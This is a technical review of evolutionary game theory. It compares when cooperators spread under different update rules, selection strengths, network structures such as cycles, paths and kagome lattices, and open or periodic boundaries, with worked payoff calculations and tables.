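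Both rules can be judged by the front. Under death-birth updating, suppose that a defector at the front dies. Three cooperators earning 5 compete for its place with two defectors earning 3T and three earning nothing, so the cooperators are ahead by 5 − 6T/5 on average. If a cooperator at the front dies, five cooperators earning 34/5 on average compete with three defectors earning 3T. The two cases are equally likely and have the same weight under weak selection. The front is therefore more likely to gain a cooperator than to lose one if

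(5 − 6T/5) + (34/5 − 3T) > 0

which means T < 59/21.

| Criterion | Deterministic imitation | Death-birth, weak selection |
|---|---|---|
| A straight front advances at the next update | T < 5/3 ≈ 1.67 | T < 59/21 ≈ 2.81 |
| The same, in the donation game | b/c > 4 | b/c > 40/19 ≈ 2.11 |
| ρC > ρD | never | T < 9/7 ≈ 1.29 |
| The same, in the donation game | never | b/c > 8 |

Death-birth updating favours cooperators more than deterministic imitation does by either criterion. The second criterion is of little use for deterministic imitation, where ρC is always zero. Comparing 5/3 with 9/7 makes deterministic imitation look more favourable only because the comparison uses the first criterion for one rule and the second for the other.

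The simulations of Roca and colleagues all use the long-run share of cooperators as their criterion, and by that criterion deterministic imitation favours cooperation more than the replicator rule does. When copying is random, the next move of a front between cooperators and defectors is a poor predictor of the long-run outcome.

### How chance changes a front

In their 2009 paper, Roca and colleagues mixed two copying rules. At each revision, a player used the replicator rule with probability ρ and otherwise copied the player with the highest payoff in its neighbourhood. They studied a prisoner's dilemma with S = −0.7 and T = 1.1 on a lattice where each player had eight neighbours. Either rule alone led to full defection, but a wide range of mixtures led to almost full cooperation.

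A straight front shows how this happens:

1. Cooperators at the front earn 5 + 3S = 2.9 and the defectors facing them earn 3T = 3.3. If everybody copies the best-paid player, the front is frozen. The defectors have no reason to switch, and the cooperators can see others behind them who earn 8.
2. A cooperator at the front happens to use the replicator rule and copies a defector. This leaves a dent in the front, and the defectors facing the dent now earn only 2T = 2.2.
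3. One of those defectors uses the replicator rule and copies a cooperator that earns more. The front now has a bump next to the dent.
4. A cooperator behind the bump has six cooperating neighbours and earns 6 + 2S = 4.6. A defector beside the bump has four and earns 4T = 4.4. If that defector copies the best-paid player, it switches to cooperation, and the same comparison then converts others along the front.

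Without randomness, the front advances if T − S < 5/3. With a little randomness, it advances if 2T − S < 3, a condition that comes from comparing the payoffs in the last step. Huberman and Glance's cooperators also had to advance by forming a bump, but they stopped because they had the lower payoff in the same comparison, whereas here the cooperator has the higher one.

Dents can also let defectors invade. The defector in the dent now touches six cooperators and earns 6T. At T = 1.1 it earns 6.6, less than the 8 earned by cooperators further back. Above T = 4/3 it earns more than 8, so the surrounding cooperators copy it and the dent spreads.

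The two conditions for an advancing front also cross at T = 4/3. A little chance therefore helps cooperators in games with a temptation below this value and a large loss from being exploited, where fronts would otherwise freeze. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, fronts advance without chance up to T = 5/3, so there are no frozen fronts for it to free, and above T = 4/3 it lets defectors invade.

Averaged over all prisoner's dilemmas in the survey, the benefit is largest when players use the replicator rule only occasionally:

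| Share of revisions using the replicator rule (ρ) | Average share of cooperators |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.204 |
| 0.1 | 0.251 |
| 0.5 | 0.222 |
| 0.9 | 0.146 |
| 1 | 0.038 |

Roca and colleagues found the same effect even when the second rule ignored payoffs and had players copy a random neighbour, as long as this was rare.

When all copying is noisy, chance can also destroy clusters of cooperators. Nowak and Sigmund describe populations at m = 1 in which cooperators die out even though an isolated cooperator has more than one offspring on average. Their clusters cannot grow much, and a single random fluctuation can eliminate a small one.

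Simulations must run longer when noise is very rare. Freeing a frozen front takes two chance events close together, so fronts are freed at a rate proportional to ρ². Reducing ρ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes this about a hundred times slower, and a run that is too short will show a frozen front where a longer one would show cooperators advancing.

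## From weak to strong selection

Weak selection makes thresholds computable, but in many populations and most lattice simulations, payoffs strongly affect which strategies spread. The cycle is a good test of whether a weak-selection threshold still holds under strong selection. On a cycle, the descendants of a single mutant form one unbroken block that grows or shrinks only at its two ends, so the threshold can be calculated exactly at any selection strength.

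### Two contests at the edge of a block

Under death-birth updating on a long cycle, two contests decide whether a block of cooperators grows. If the defector at the edge dies, the cooperator at the edge competes for its place with a defector one step further back. If the cooperator at the edge dies, the cooperator behind it competes with the defector at the edge. Their accumulated payoffs are:

| Who dies | Competing cooperator | Competing defector |
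|---|---|---|
| Defector at the edge | R + S | 2P |
| Cooperator at the edge | 2R | T + P |

Under weak selection, the two payoff differences add up, which explains Ohtsuki and Nowak's condition for large cycles, 3R + S > T + 3P. When fitness equals payoff, the payoff ratios matter instead of the differences, which explains their second condition, R(R + S) > P(T + P).

The second condition does not apply directly to the donation game, where some payoffs are negative and fitness must be positive. Adding a baseline m to every payoff solves this. A player's fitness is then 2m plus its payoff, which is proportional to 1 + δ × payoff with δ = 1/(2m), so a large m means weak selection and a small m means strong selection. For the donation game with c = 1, where m must exceed 1, the condition simplifies to

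(b − 2)(2m + b − 1) > 0

The second factor is always positive, so the threshold is b = 2 at every selection strength. In the weak prisoner's dilemma the threshold moves:

T < 3 + 1/m

In terms of δ, the condition is T < 3 + 2δ, so the threshold is 3.02 at δ = 0.01 and 3.2 at δ = 0.1. The formula for converting thresholds between the two games no longer works, since it would convert T = 3.2 to b/c = 1.91.

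The payoffs explain the difference. In the donation game, the cooperator at the edge earns b − 2 and competes with a defector earning 0, while the cooperator behind it earns 2b − 2 and competes with a defector earning b. The cooperator's lead is b − 2 in both contests, so at b = 2 both are ties under any rule that gives equal fitness to equal payoffs.

In the weak prisoner's dilemma, the cooperator earns 1 against the defector's 0 in the first contest and 2 against the defector's T in the second. At T = 3, the cooperator is ahead by 1 in the first contest and behind by 1 in the second. Whether these differences cancel depends on how payoff translates into fitness. Under linear fitness, the step from 0 to 1 is proportionally larger than the step from 2 to 3, which favours the cooperator. Under exponential fitness, equal payoff differences always produce equal fitness ratios, so the two contests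 cancel exactly.

In *Optional games on cycles and complete graphs*, Jeong, Oh and colleagues (2014) derive a closed formula for the fixation probability with exponential fitness. The formula implies that on a very long cycle, the condition is 3R + S > T + 3P at every selection strength. The shift of 1/m therefore comes from the linear fitness function, not from strong selection as such.

The thresholds for the other update rules also stay the same in the donation game. Under birth-death updating, the only contest is between the two players at the edge, and Ohtsuki and Nowak find the same condition under weak and strong selection, R + S > T + P, which the donation game never meets. For imitation, their strong-selection condition with the baseline added becomes 2(b − 4)(2m + b − 1) > 0, and the threshold stays at 4.

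### A lone cooperator's first step

These results describe a block that already has several members. A lone cooperator has a harder start, and strong selection makes it much harder.

Altrock, Traulsen and Nowak (2017), in *Evolutionary games on cycles with strong selection*, give the probabilities of gaining and losing a place at every stage, using death-birth updating, exponential fitness and accumulated payoffs. Take the donation game with c = 1. A lone cooperator pays 2 and receives nothing. If one of its neighbours dies, it competes with a defector that earns 0, and wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)). In each time step, one of its two neighbours dies with probability 2/N and the cooperator itself dies with probability 1/N. Its chance of gaining a second member before it disappears is therefore

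2/(3 + e^(2β))

The benefit b does not appear, because a lone cooperator has nobody to receive it from. With 100 players, this chance falls below the neutral value of 1/100 once β exceeds about 2.64, and no benefit, however large, can then raise the fixation probability to that value.

The actual limit is lower, because a pair of cooperators has a similar weakness. If one dies, the other earns b − 2 and competes with a defector that earns b, so it is behind by 2 regardless of b. As b grows without bound, the fixation probability approaches 1/(e^(2β) + 3/2), which falls below 1/100 at β ≈ 2.30.

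The comparison with a lone defector gives a different answer. Multiplying the ratios of gain to loss over all stages gives

ρC/ρD = e^(β[(N − 4)(b − 2) − 4])

This exceeds 1 exactly when b > 2 + 4/(N − 4), which is the weak-selection threshold for a finite cycle. β affects the size of the ratio but not the point at which it passes 1. For 100 players, the formulas give:

| β | Threshold in b for ρC > ρD | Threshold in b for ρC > 1/N | ρC when b = 3 |
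|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.04 | 2.04 | 0.015 |
| 0.1 | 2.04 | 2.04 | 0.070 |
| 0.5 | 2.04 | 2.05 | 0.119 |
| 1 | 2.04 | 2.08 | 0.076 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.40 | 0.015 |
| 2.5 | 2.04 | none | 0.006 |

Whether strong selection has moved the threshold depends on the criterion. At β = 2.5 and b = 3, a lone cooperator takes over with probability 0.006, which is lower than a neutral mutant's probability. A lone defector takes over with probability around 10⁻¹⁰². Selection therefore opposes both invasions, but it opposes the defector's far more strongly.

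The last column rises to a peak of about 0.12 near β = 0.4 and then falls. Weak selection hardly helps a block that has formed, and strong selection stops the block from forming. McAvoy and colleagues describe a similar "sweet spot" in other models, where there is enough noise for rare mutants to become established and enough selection for them to then spread. There, this balance lets prosocial traits evolve where earlier work suggested they could not.

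### Why death-birth updating stays random

Under death-birth updating, chance still affects the outcome even when selection is very strong. The fitter neighbour always fills the empty place, but a random death decides which place becomes empty. A mutant that would win every contest can therefore die before its first one. The mutant and its two neighbours are equally likely to die first, so the mutant disappears with probability 1/3 and takes over with probability 2/3.

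The same reasoning gives the time a successful takeover needs. The lone mutant waits N/3 steps on average until it or a neighbour dies. At each of the next N − 3 stages, one of the two players just outside the block must die, which takes N/2 steps. The last resident dies after N more steps. The total is

N/3 + (N − 3) × N/2 + N = N²/2 − N/6

Birth-death updating is much faster, because the parent is chosen by fitness from the whole population. If the mutants at the edge are the fittest players, the parent is always one of them. The first step therefore always adds a second mutant. After that, each offspring is equally likely to replace a resident or another mutant, so each further gain takes two steps on average, and the expected total is 2N − 3 steps.

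Altrock and colleagues checked these times on a cycle of ten players, using 10,000 successful takeovers for each case. In their prisoner's dilemma, the mutant is a defector, the benefit is 8 and the cost is 5.

| Case | Formula | Simulated mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 165 | 158.3 | 92.0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, death-birth, β = 10 | 48.3 | 48.4 | 15.5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, birth-death, β = 10 | 17 | 16.9 | 4.0 |
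| Snowdrift game, death-birth, β = 10 | 223.3 | 218.1 | 168.9 |

In the snowdrift game, a takeover takes longer under strong selection than without selection. The player at the edge of each block earns more than the player just behind the edge of the other block, so when an edge player dies, the edge player of the other strategy wins the empty place. The two edge players are equally likely to die, so the boundary between the blocks moves at random even though each contest has a certain winner. The takeover time therefore grows with N³, as it does without selection.

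The same thing happens in the weak prisoner's dilemma when T is above 2. With exponential fitness, the threshold on a long cycle is 3, so selection favours defectors at T = 4. Stronger selection does not move this threshold but makes it harder to detect, because gains and losses become almost equally likely. At the edge of a long block, cooperators make 0.85 gains for every loss when β = 0.5, and 0.993 when β = 5.

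Strong selection can also hide an outcome by delaying it. Birth-death updating has no threshold in the donation game, so defectors have the advantage wherever they meet cooperators. Suppose that b is above 2 and β is large. A lone defector among cooperators earns 2b, the highest payoff, and reproduces at once. The two defectors now earn b each, while cooperators with two cooperating neighbours earn 2b − 2. Nearly all parents then come from this group of cooperators, and their offspring only replace other cooperators. The defectors' next gain takes roughly N × e^(β(b − 2)) steps, or about 15,000 for N = 100, b = 4 and β = 2.5. Altrock and colleagues describe such populations as immune to a takeover by defectors. This is correct in the limit of infinite β, but at any finite β the takeover is only delayed, for so long that a simulation of ordinary length would show stable cooperation.

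### Noise on lattices with and without triangles

On two-dimensional lattices, no exact calculation covers all selection strengths. The evidence comes mainly from simulations by physicists, who usually combine the weak prisoner's dilemma with pairwise comparison, accumulated payoffs and one revision at a time. They count cooperation as successful if cooperators survive in the long run, and they measure selection by the noise K = 1/β.

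*Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices* (Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki, 2005) measured the highest temptation at which cooperators survive on three networks. Each player had four neighbours and did not play against itself. The lattices had periodic boundaries and 400 to 2,000 players per side.

| Network | Triangles | Highest T as noise rises from zero |
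|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | None | Starts at 1, peaks near K = 0.32, falls back towards 1 |
| Groups of four, all linked to one another, with one outside link per player | Only within groups | Almost the same as the square lattice |
| Kagome lattice, made of triangles that share corners | Connected throughout | Starts at 3/2 and falls steadily |

Lowering the noise in a simulation can improve cooperation or make it collapse, depending on the lattice. Szabó and colleagues conjecture that cooperation survives as noise approaches zero only if overlapping triangles span the whole network.

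Comparing a few payoffs suggests why. Consider a two-by-two block of cooperators on the square lattice, where A and B are neighbours in the block. Each earns 2. A defector X next to A earns T, which is less than 2, so X soon copies A. Once X cooperates, the defector Y next to B touches both B and X and earns 2T. B still earns 2, because X is not its neighbour. If T is above 1, Y earns more than B, and B copies Y. The block therefore breaks up because it grew, and larger blocks have the same weakness at their corners.

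On the kagome lattice, each cooperator in a triangle of three earns 2 if its other neighbours defect. One of them, A, also belongs to a second triangle with two defectors, X and Y. If X copies A, Y earns 2T from A and X, but A has also gained a cooperating neighbour and now earns 3. In a triangle, a defector who exploits the new cooperator also borders the cooperator who gained from it, so Y competes with A and earns more only if T is above 3/2, the threshold that the simulations approach at zero noise.

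Isolated groups of four do not help, for a related reason. When cooperation enters a new group through its outside link, the first member to switch earns 1, while each defector around it earns T. These defectors are not neighbours of the cooperator that the first member copied.

Moderate noise helps cooperation on the square lattice because it makes imitation more random when payoffs are close than when they are far apart. With T = 1.02, raising K from 0 to 0.32 lowers the probability that a cooperator earning 2 copies a defector earning 2.04 from 1 to 0.53, but a defector earning 1.02 still copies a cooperator earning 2 with probability 0.96. As noise increases further, all copying probabilities approach 1/2 and the threshold returns to 1. This limit agrees with weak-selection theory, in which pairwise comparison in a large population gives σ = 1, so cooperation requires T < 1.

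Preliminary simulations by Szabó and colleagues support the conjecture for several other networks. The triangular lattice, the square lattice with eight neighbours and a random network built from triangles that share corners all behave like the kagome lattice. On the cubic and honeycomb lattices, which have no triangles, cooperators die out as noise approaches zero. Szabó and colleagues also list the body-centred cubic lattice with eight neighbours as a supporting case, but if only nearest neighbours are linked, that lattice has no triangles and so counts against the conjecture.

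Here pair approximation predicts a threshold of T = 2 for the square lattice at vanishing noise, but simulations give 1. The players A, B, Y and X in the example above form a loop of four, and pair approximation does not account for loops. Szabó and colleagues obtained the correct limit with approximations that track blocks of two by two or three by three players. Pair approximation can therefore give the right threshold for death-birth updating under weak selection but be wrong by a factor of two on the same lattice when the update rule and selection strength change.

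Letting players play against themselves also changes the result at low noise. Szabó and Tőke studied the square lattice with self-interaction in 1998:

| Neighbours | Noise K | Cooperators survive below |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | T = 1.8472 |
| 4 | 0.5 | T = 1.6644 |
| 8 | 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5 | less than T = 1.4 in each case |

If players also play against themselves, player B in the two-by-two block earns 3 instead of 2 and loses to Y only if T is above 3/2. Self-interaction therefore protects the block as a triangle would. This difference alone may explain why one study finds a threshold of 1.85 at K = 0.1 and a similar-looking study finds one near 1.

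Szabó and Tőke also found that, at K = 0.5 with four neighbours, defectors die out if T is below 1.2687. A lone defector soon converts a neighbour, which lowers its own payoff. If T is below 4/3, one of the two then switches back, so a small group of defectors wanders about the lattice. Noise occasionally splits or eliminates such a group, and groups that meet can merge. Under deterministic imitation, the groups stay in place permanently, so their number depends on the starting pattern.

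The share of cooperators falls continuously to zero as T approaches the upper threshold, roughly in proportion to (threshold − T)^0.56. Halving the distance to the threshold reduces the share by only about a third, so the final drop is steep. Fluctuations are large near the threshold, and on a small lattice they can eliminate cooperators even when T is below the true threshold, so Szabó and Tőke used up to a million players.

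At very low noise, the steps known from deterministic imitation reappear. Szabó and Tőke saw them at T = 4/3 and 3/2 with four neighbours. *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game* (2026) derives the corresponding steps for a public goods game in which each player's return comes only from its own group. The group multiplies all contributions by r and shares them equally. Without noise, the outcome for players with k neighbours can change only where r = (k + 1)/n for some whole number n. With four neighbours, these values are 5, 2.5, 1.67, 1.25 and so on. When noise is very high, coexistence disappears and cooperators win only if r exceeds k + 1, the point at which a player gets its own contribution back in full and the dilemma ends.

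### Which limit comes first

Analytic thresholds often assume both weak selection and a large population. *The limits of weak selection and large population size in evolutionary game theory* (2016) distinguishes two ways of combining these assumptions, where w is selection strength and N is population size. In the wN limit, selection becomes weak first, so N × w is far below 1. In the Nw limit, the population becomes large first, and N × w is far above 1.

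On a long cycle with death-birth updating, c = 1 and small β, the fixation probability of a lone cooperator is approximately

ρC ≈ x/(1 − e^(−Nx)), where x = β(b − 2)

If Nx is very small, this is 1/N + x/2. If Nx is large and b is above 2, it is x. Jeong and colleagues obtain these two limits for the donation game. With β = 0.001, b = 3 and 100,000 players, the first formula gives 0.00051, about half the correct value of 0.001. It still gives the right direction, because the threshold is 2 in both formulas.

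With a third strategy, even the threshold can depend on the order. Jeong and colleagues add "loners", who opt out of the game, and in any encounter with a loner both players receive a fixed payoff g. Mutations are rare, and cooperation succeeds if cooperators are more common than defectors on average. With c = 1 and g = 0.1, their conditions for a very large population become:

| Update rule | Selection becomes weak first | Population becomes large first |
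|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | b > 1.57 | b > 1.85 |
| Birth-death | b > 5 | No threshold |

When selection becomes weak before the population becomes large, every strategy can invade every other with a probability close to 1/N, and the small differences between these probabilities combine into a condition that does not contain g. When the population becomes large first, a disadvantaged mutant has almost no chance of invading, so which strategy is more common depends on which invasions are possible. In that case, under birth-death updating, cooperators are more common only if g exceeds 2c, and the condition does not depend on b.

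The usual label "weak selection" does not show which limit applies. Selection at β = 0.01 looks weak, but with 10,000 players Nβ is 100. Jeong and colleagues calculated the case with loners at this population size for Nw = 0.01 and Nw = 100, and each result matched the prediction for its limit.

### Networks without an exact solution

The cycle is easy to analyse because a population of N players has only N − 1 intermediate stages. On a general network the position of every cooperator matters, and 100 players can form about 10³⁰ patterns. According to Allen and colleagues, Ibsen-Jensen, Chatterjee and Nowak proved in 2015 that no closed formula or polynomial-time algorithm can determine which strategies succeed on every graph at arbitrary selection strength, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The running time of a polynomial-time algorithm grows no faster than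 some fixed power of the population size.

Weak selection avoids the problem because coalescence times involve only pairs of players. The 2015 result is about computing exact answers on the hardest networks, so it does not rule out formulas for special cases such as cycles and stars. Simulation can still estimate a fixation probability on any particular network.

The accuracy of the weak-selection formula under stronger selection therefore has to be tested empirically. Allen and colleagues found good agreement with simulations at a fitness cost of 2.5%, which other researchers had measured for a cooperative behaviour in yeast. The simulations used δ = 0.025 and c = 1 on networks of 100 players from four random-graph models. Nδ is 2.5 in these runs, so the formula was accurate somewhat outside the range in which its derivation strictly holds.

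*Coupling with opinion dynamics promotes prosocial behavior in multilayer networks* (2026) links a cooperation game on one network to a second network where one type has a constant advantage. Its simulations at selection strength δ = 0.2 depart from the weak-selection prediction, but the coupling still promotes cooperation, as it does at δ = 0.02.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, study games in which mutual cooperation leads to a more profitable game in the next round. In one of their networks, letting the game change in this way lowers the weak-selection threshold in the donation game from about 9.9 to 6.8. In a snowdrift game, it raises the threshold. Both effects kept their direction in simulations with strong selection, although some networks did not support cooperation whether or not the game changed.

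These two studies suggest that the direction of an effect is more robust than the exact threshold, but a qualitative result can also fail as selection strengthens. *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks* (Chen, Chen and Fu, 2026) models players who interact in two separate settings and add up the payoffs. Under weak selection, the condition for cooperation in each setting does not depend on the other. With stronger selection, simulations show that adding a second setting can change the level of cooperation in the first, even when the traits that determine who meets whom are independent. A likely reason is that fitness is exponential in the summed payoff, so the two payoffs add to first order, but the second-order term contains their product.

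Birth-death updating gives no threshold on unweighted regular networks, but *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks* (Chowdhury, 2026) shows that unequal tie strengths can create one, using averaged payoffs and the criterion ρC > ρD. Some sites often send offspring to their neighbours but almost never receive any from them, so the players around each one come to share the strategy of the player there. On a path of six players, two such groups then compete as units, with cooperators earning b − c each and defectors earning 0. As the tie strengths become more unequal, the threshold approaches b/c = 1.

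Chowdhury proves that no arrangement of ties can bring the threshold below 1 at any positive selection strength that lets all players reproduce. When a cooperator and a defector are neighbours, the cooperator has at least one defecting partner and the defector has at least one cooperating partner. The cooperator's share of cooperating partners therefore exceeds the defector's by less than 1, if at all, so its extra benefit is less than b. If b is no larger than c, the cooperator earns less than any neighbouring defector, and every increasing fitness function gives it lower fitness.

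The limiting threshold of 1 for two separate groups also holds at any fixed selection strength. Smaller networks have higher limits under weak selection: 3/2 on a cycle of five, 3 on a cycle of four and 7 on a path of five. There, cooperators must win further contests before or during the competition between groups. Stronger selection changes the outcome of those contests. This shifts the thresholds and can remove them, much as it does for the lone cooperator on the unweighted cycle.

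## Open and periodic boundaries

Players at an open boundary have fewer neighbours, and under death-birth updating they also have fewer rivals two steps away. Ties near the boundary are more often mutual, since a player with a single neighbour always interacts with that neighbour. A cluster of cooperators at the boundary also has fewer sides exposed to defectors.

Periodic boundaries remove these effects, but they let a pattern travel round the torus and meet itself. *Layered Cellular Automata* (2023) describes a periodic lattice as mathematically equivalent to an infinite one, but this holds only if the pattern on the infinite lattice repeats every L cells, where L is the width of the torus. *Cooperative behaviour in complex systems* (2009) notes that periodic boundaries remove edge effects but leave finite-size effects.

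### Four and five players

The smallest informative case has four players, death-birth updating, weak selection and averaged payoffs. On a cycle of four, players 1 and 3 compete to replace player 2 or 4 when either dies. Players 1 and 3 have the same two neighbours, so they receive the same benefits. Their payoffs can differ only by the cost of cooperating, so no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation.

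Cutting the link between players 4 and 1 turns the cycle into a path. Players 1 and 3 still compete for player 2's place, but player 1 now interacts only with player 2, while player 3 interacts with players 2 and 4. If players 1 and 2 cooperate and players 3 and 4 defect, player 1 earns b − c and player 3 earns b/2, so player 1 earns more when b > 2c. On the cycle, player 1 earns c less than player 3 for any b.

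The threshold for a takeover depends on all the arrangements that can arise, so it requires the coalescence times. The path looks the same from both ends, which leaves four unknowns:

- τ(1,2) = 1 + τ(1,3)/4
- τ(2,3) = 1 + τ(1,3)/2
- τ(1,4) = 1 + τ(1,3)
- τ(1,3) = 1 + τ(2,3)/2 + τ(1,2)/4 + τ(1,4)/4

Substituting the first three into the fourth gives τ(1,3) = 2 + (9/16) × τ(1,3), so τ(1,3) = 32/7. The other three values are 15/7, 23/7 and 39/7.

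The next step is to average these times over random walks that start at a player chosen in proportion to its number of links.

- One step is equally likely to use any of the three links, so t₁ = (15/7 + 23/7 + 15/7)/3 = 53/21.
- Two steps end two places away with probability 1/3 and otherwise return to the start, so t₂ = (1/3) × 32/7 = 32/21.
- Three steps join an end player and its neighbour with probability 1/2, the two middle players with probability 5/12 and the two ends with probability 1/12, so t₃ = 61/21.

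The threshold is t₂/(t₃ − t₁) = 32/8 = 4. For five players, the same method gives a threshold of 145/46, or about 3.15, on the path, and the formula for regular networks gives 6 on the cycle.

| Players | Cycle: b/c above | Path: b/c above | Cycle: T below | Path: T below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | 4 | None | 1.67 |
| 5 | 6 | 3.15 | 1.40 | 1.93 |

The last two columns convert the thresholds to the weak prisoner's dilemma, using the criterion ρC > ρD.

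These results agree with the survey of small graphs by Allen and colleagues. The path is the only connected graph of four players with a positive threshold. The cycle and the star have infinite thresholds, and the other three graphs have negative ones. Of the 21 connected graphs of five players, seven have positive thresholds, including the cycle and the path. However, an open boundary is not always enough. With three players, the path has an infinite threshold and the triangle a negative one, so selection favours cooperation on neither.

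### How often a choice is returned

Allen and colleagues also express the threshold in terms of how often ties are mutual. Suppose a player chooses a random neighbour, and that neighbour then chooses one of its own neighbours at random. Let p be the probability that the neighbour chooses the first player. On a cycle, p is 1/2 for every player. On a path of at least four players, p is 3/4 for a player next to an end, because one of its two neighbours has nobody else to choose, and 1/2 for all the others, including the end players.

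The formula also uses the remeeting time, which is how long two random walkers who start at the same player take to meet again. Let R be its average, weighted by each player's number of links, and let p̄ be the average of p, weighted by links and remeeting time. Then

(b/c)* = (R − 2)/(R p̄ − 2)

| Network | R | p̄ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle of 4 | 4 | 0.5 | None |
| Path of 4 | 3.52 | 0.676 | 4 |
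| Cycle of 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Path of 5 | 4.44 | 0.625 | 3.15 |

Opening the cycle has two opposing effects. The walkers meet again sooner, which works against cooperation. With R = 3.52 and p̄ still at 0.5, there would be no threshold. But the ties also become more mutual, which raises p̄ and outweighs the effect of meeting sooner.

On a longer path, still only two players have p = 3/4, and their share of the average shrinks towards zero. R grows with the population, so the 2s in the formula stop mattering, and the threshold approaches 1/p̄ = 2 on both networks. Solving the coalescence equations for longer paths gives:

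| Players | Cycle | Path |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.00 | 2.84 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 2.43 |
| 20 | 2.25 | 2.20 |
| 100 | 2.042 | 2.039 |

The boundary changes the threshold by about 2% with 20 players and by about 0.1% with 100. With 100 players, the thresholds on both networks are still 2% above the limit of 2, so population size affects the threshold far more than the boundary does.

On a path, the starting position matters even without selection. Under death-birth updating, a neutral mutant takes over with a probability proportional to its number of links. On a path of four nodes, this probability is 1/6 for a mutant that starts at an end and 1/3 for one that starts in the middle. The benchmark of 1/N is correct only when averaged over random starting positions, so a simulation that always places the mutant in the middle of an open line should use 1/(N − 1) instead.

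### Opening the cycle gradually

The link does not have to disappear completely. Chowdhury analyses a four-player cycle whose links have strengths 1, q, Q and q, in order round the ring. Under death-birth updating and weak selection, the benefit of cooperation cancels exactly when Q = q², as in the ordinary cycle, where every link has strength 1.

With q = 1 and any other value of Q, the coalescence equations give

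(b/c)* = 4 × ((1 + Q)/(1 − Q))²

| Strength of one tie (Q) | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 0.9 | 1,444 |
| 0.5 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 5.98 |
| 0 (path) | 4 |

Weakening one tie by a tenth makes the threshold finite, though too high to matter in practice. Strengthening the tie also makes it finite, since Q = 2 gives the same threshold as Q = 0.5. The infinite threshold on the four-player cycle therefore depends on a perfect symmetry that few real groups of four would have.

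### What accumulated payoffs change

When payoffs are averaged, an end player's single game determines its whole payoff, whereas each of the other players' two games contributes half. When payoffs are accumulated, an end player's payoff varies less than the others' because it plays one game instead of two, so selection acts on it more weakly.

Accumulating payoffs rather than averaging them hardly changes the thresholds on short paths, according to the formula from Allen and colleagues. With four players, the threshold is exactly 4 either way. With five, it is 3.147 for accumulated payoffs and 3.152 for averaged ones. The difference is larger on an open 3 × 3 lattice where players interact with up to four neighbours. There, the threshold is 5.78 for accumulated payoffs and 5.60 for averaged ones.

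The choice matters much more under deterministic imitation. In the weak prisoner's dilemma on an open lattice with up to eight neighbours per player, no self-interaction and accumulated payoffs, a single defector in the interior spreads among cooperators as soon as T exceeds 1, as it would on a torus. At a wall, the defector has only five neighbours to exploit and earns 5T. The cooperators diagonally inward from it earn 7, and cooperators one row further in earn 8. The defector therefore switches to cooperation if T < 1.4, and its neighbours copy it only if T > 1.6.

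| Position of the lone defector | Switches to cooperation | Stays alone | Spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interior | Never | Never | T above 1 |
| Wall | T below 7/5 | T between 7/5 and 8/5 | T above 8/5 |
| Corner | T below 7/3 | T between 7/3 and 8/3 | T above 8/3 |

At T = 1.3, for example, a lone defector at a wall disappears after one step, while one on a torus starts a cycle that never ends. Averaging payoffs removes the protection that walls give cooperators, because a lone defector then earns T at any site and no cooperator can earn more than 1.

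Where a long straight front meets the wall at a right angle, the defector at the wall switches to cooperation under the same condition as defectors elsewhere on the front, T < 5/3. This is because its neighbours in the next row include a cooperator that earns 5 and a defector that earns 3T.

Walls can create new thresholds when payoffs are averaged over neighbours, but not when they are summed, because every summed payoff is still a whole number or a whole number times T. For example, a cooperator at a wall with four cooperators among its five neighbours averages 0.8, and an interior defector with six among its eight averages 0.75T. These payoffs are equal at T = 16/15, a value that cannot occur on a torus with eight neighbours per site.

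### How much of a lattice is edge

An L × L lattice has 4L − 4 edge cells, so their share is (4L − 4)/L².

| Lattice | Share of edge cells |
|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 89% |
| 20 × 20 | 19% |
| 100 × 100 | 4% |
| 200 × 200 | 2% |
| 999 × 999 | 0.4% |

As the population grows, this share falls much more slowly than it does on a line, where only two of 10,000 players are at the ends. In *Pavlovian Prisoner's Dilemma in one-dimensional cellular automata*, Pereira and Martinez (2009) also note that boundary effects are smaller in one dimension than in higher ones, but they still use periodic boundaries.

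The 3 × 3 lattice is small enough for an exact calculation. Under death-birth updating with averaged payoffs, the threshold is 28 on the torus, where every player has four neighbours. It falls to 5.60 on the lattice with open boundaries, where corner players have two neighbours, players in the middle of a side have three, and only the centre player has four.

For larger open lattices, the average number of neighbours, 4 − 4/L, gives a rough estimate of how much opening the boundary changes the threshold. If all players had the same remeeting time, p̄ would be exactly one divided by this average. Edge players are likely to have shorter remeeting times, as they do on the 3 × 3 lattice, and this reduces their influence on p̄. Opening the boundary should therefore lower the threshold by no more than about 5% when L is 20 and about 1% when L is 100. On the 20 × 20 lattice, this reduction could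 outweigh the finite-size correction, which raises the threshold on the torus from 4 to 4.06.

### Simulations with walls

Most lattice studies, including recent ones such as *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2026), use periodic boundaries. The best-known exception is Nowak and May's experiment with one defector at the centre of a 99 × 99 lattice. Wu and colleagues used open boundaries, usually called fixed boundaries in this literature, to reproduce its published patterns for generations 30, 217, 219 and 221.

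The boundary cannot have affected the first of these patterns. Defection spreads by at most one cell per generation, so by generation 30 it has reached at most 30 cells from the centre, and the nearest wall is 49 cells away. The walls could have affected the three later patterns and the billion-generation transient that followed, so there is no reason to expect the transient to last exactly as long on a torus.

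Alfaro and Sanjuán (2023), in *Hamming distance as a measure of spatial chaos in evolutionary games*, ran the same game with fixed boundaries on lattices of 99 × 99 and 999 × 999 players. On the larger lattice, the share of cooperators again changed in steps as T rose, and defectors dominated above T = 2, the limit for straight fronts with self-interaction. Patterns that looked fractal on the smaller lattice consisted of clusters of similar size on the larger one. Because both lattices had fixed boundaries, the comparison shows an effect of size but cannot isolate an effect of the boundary.

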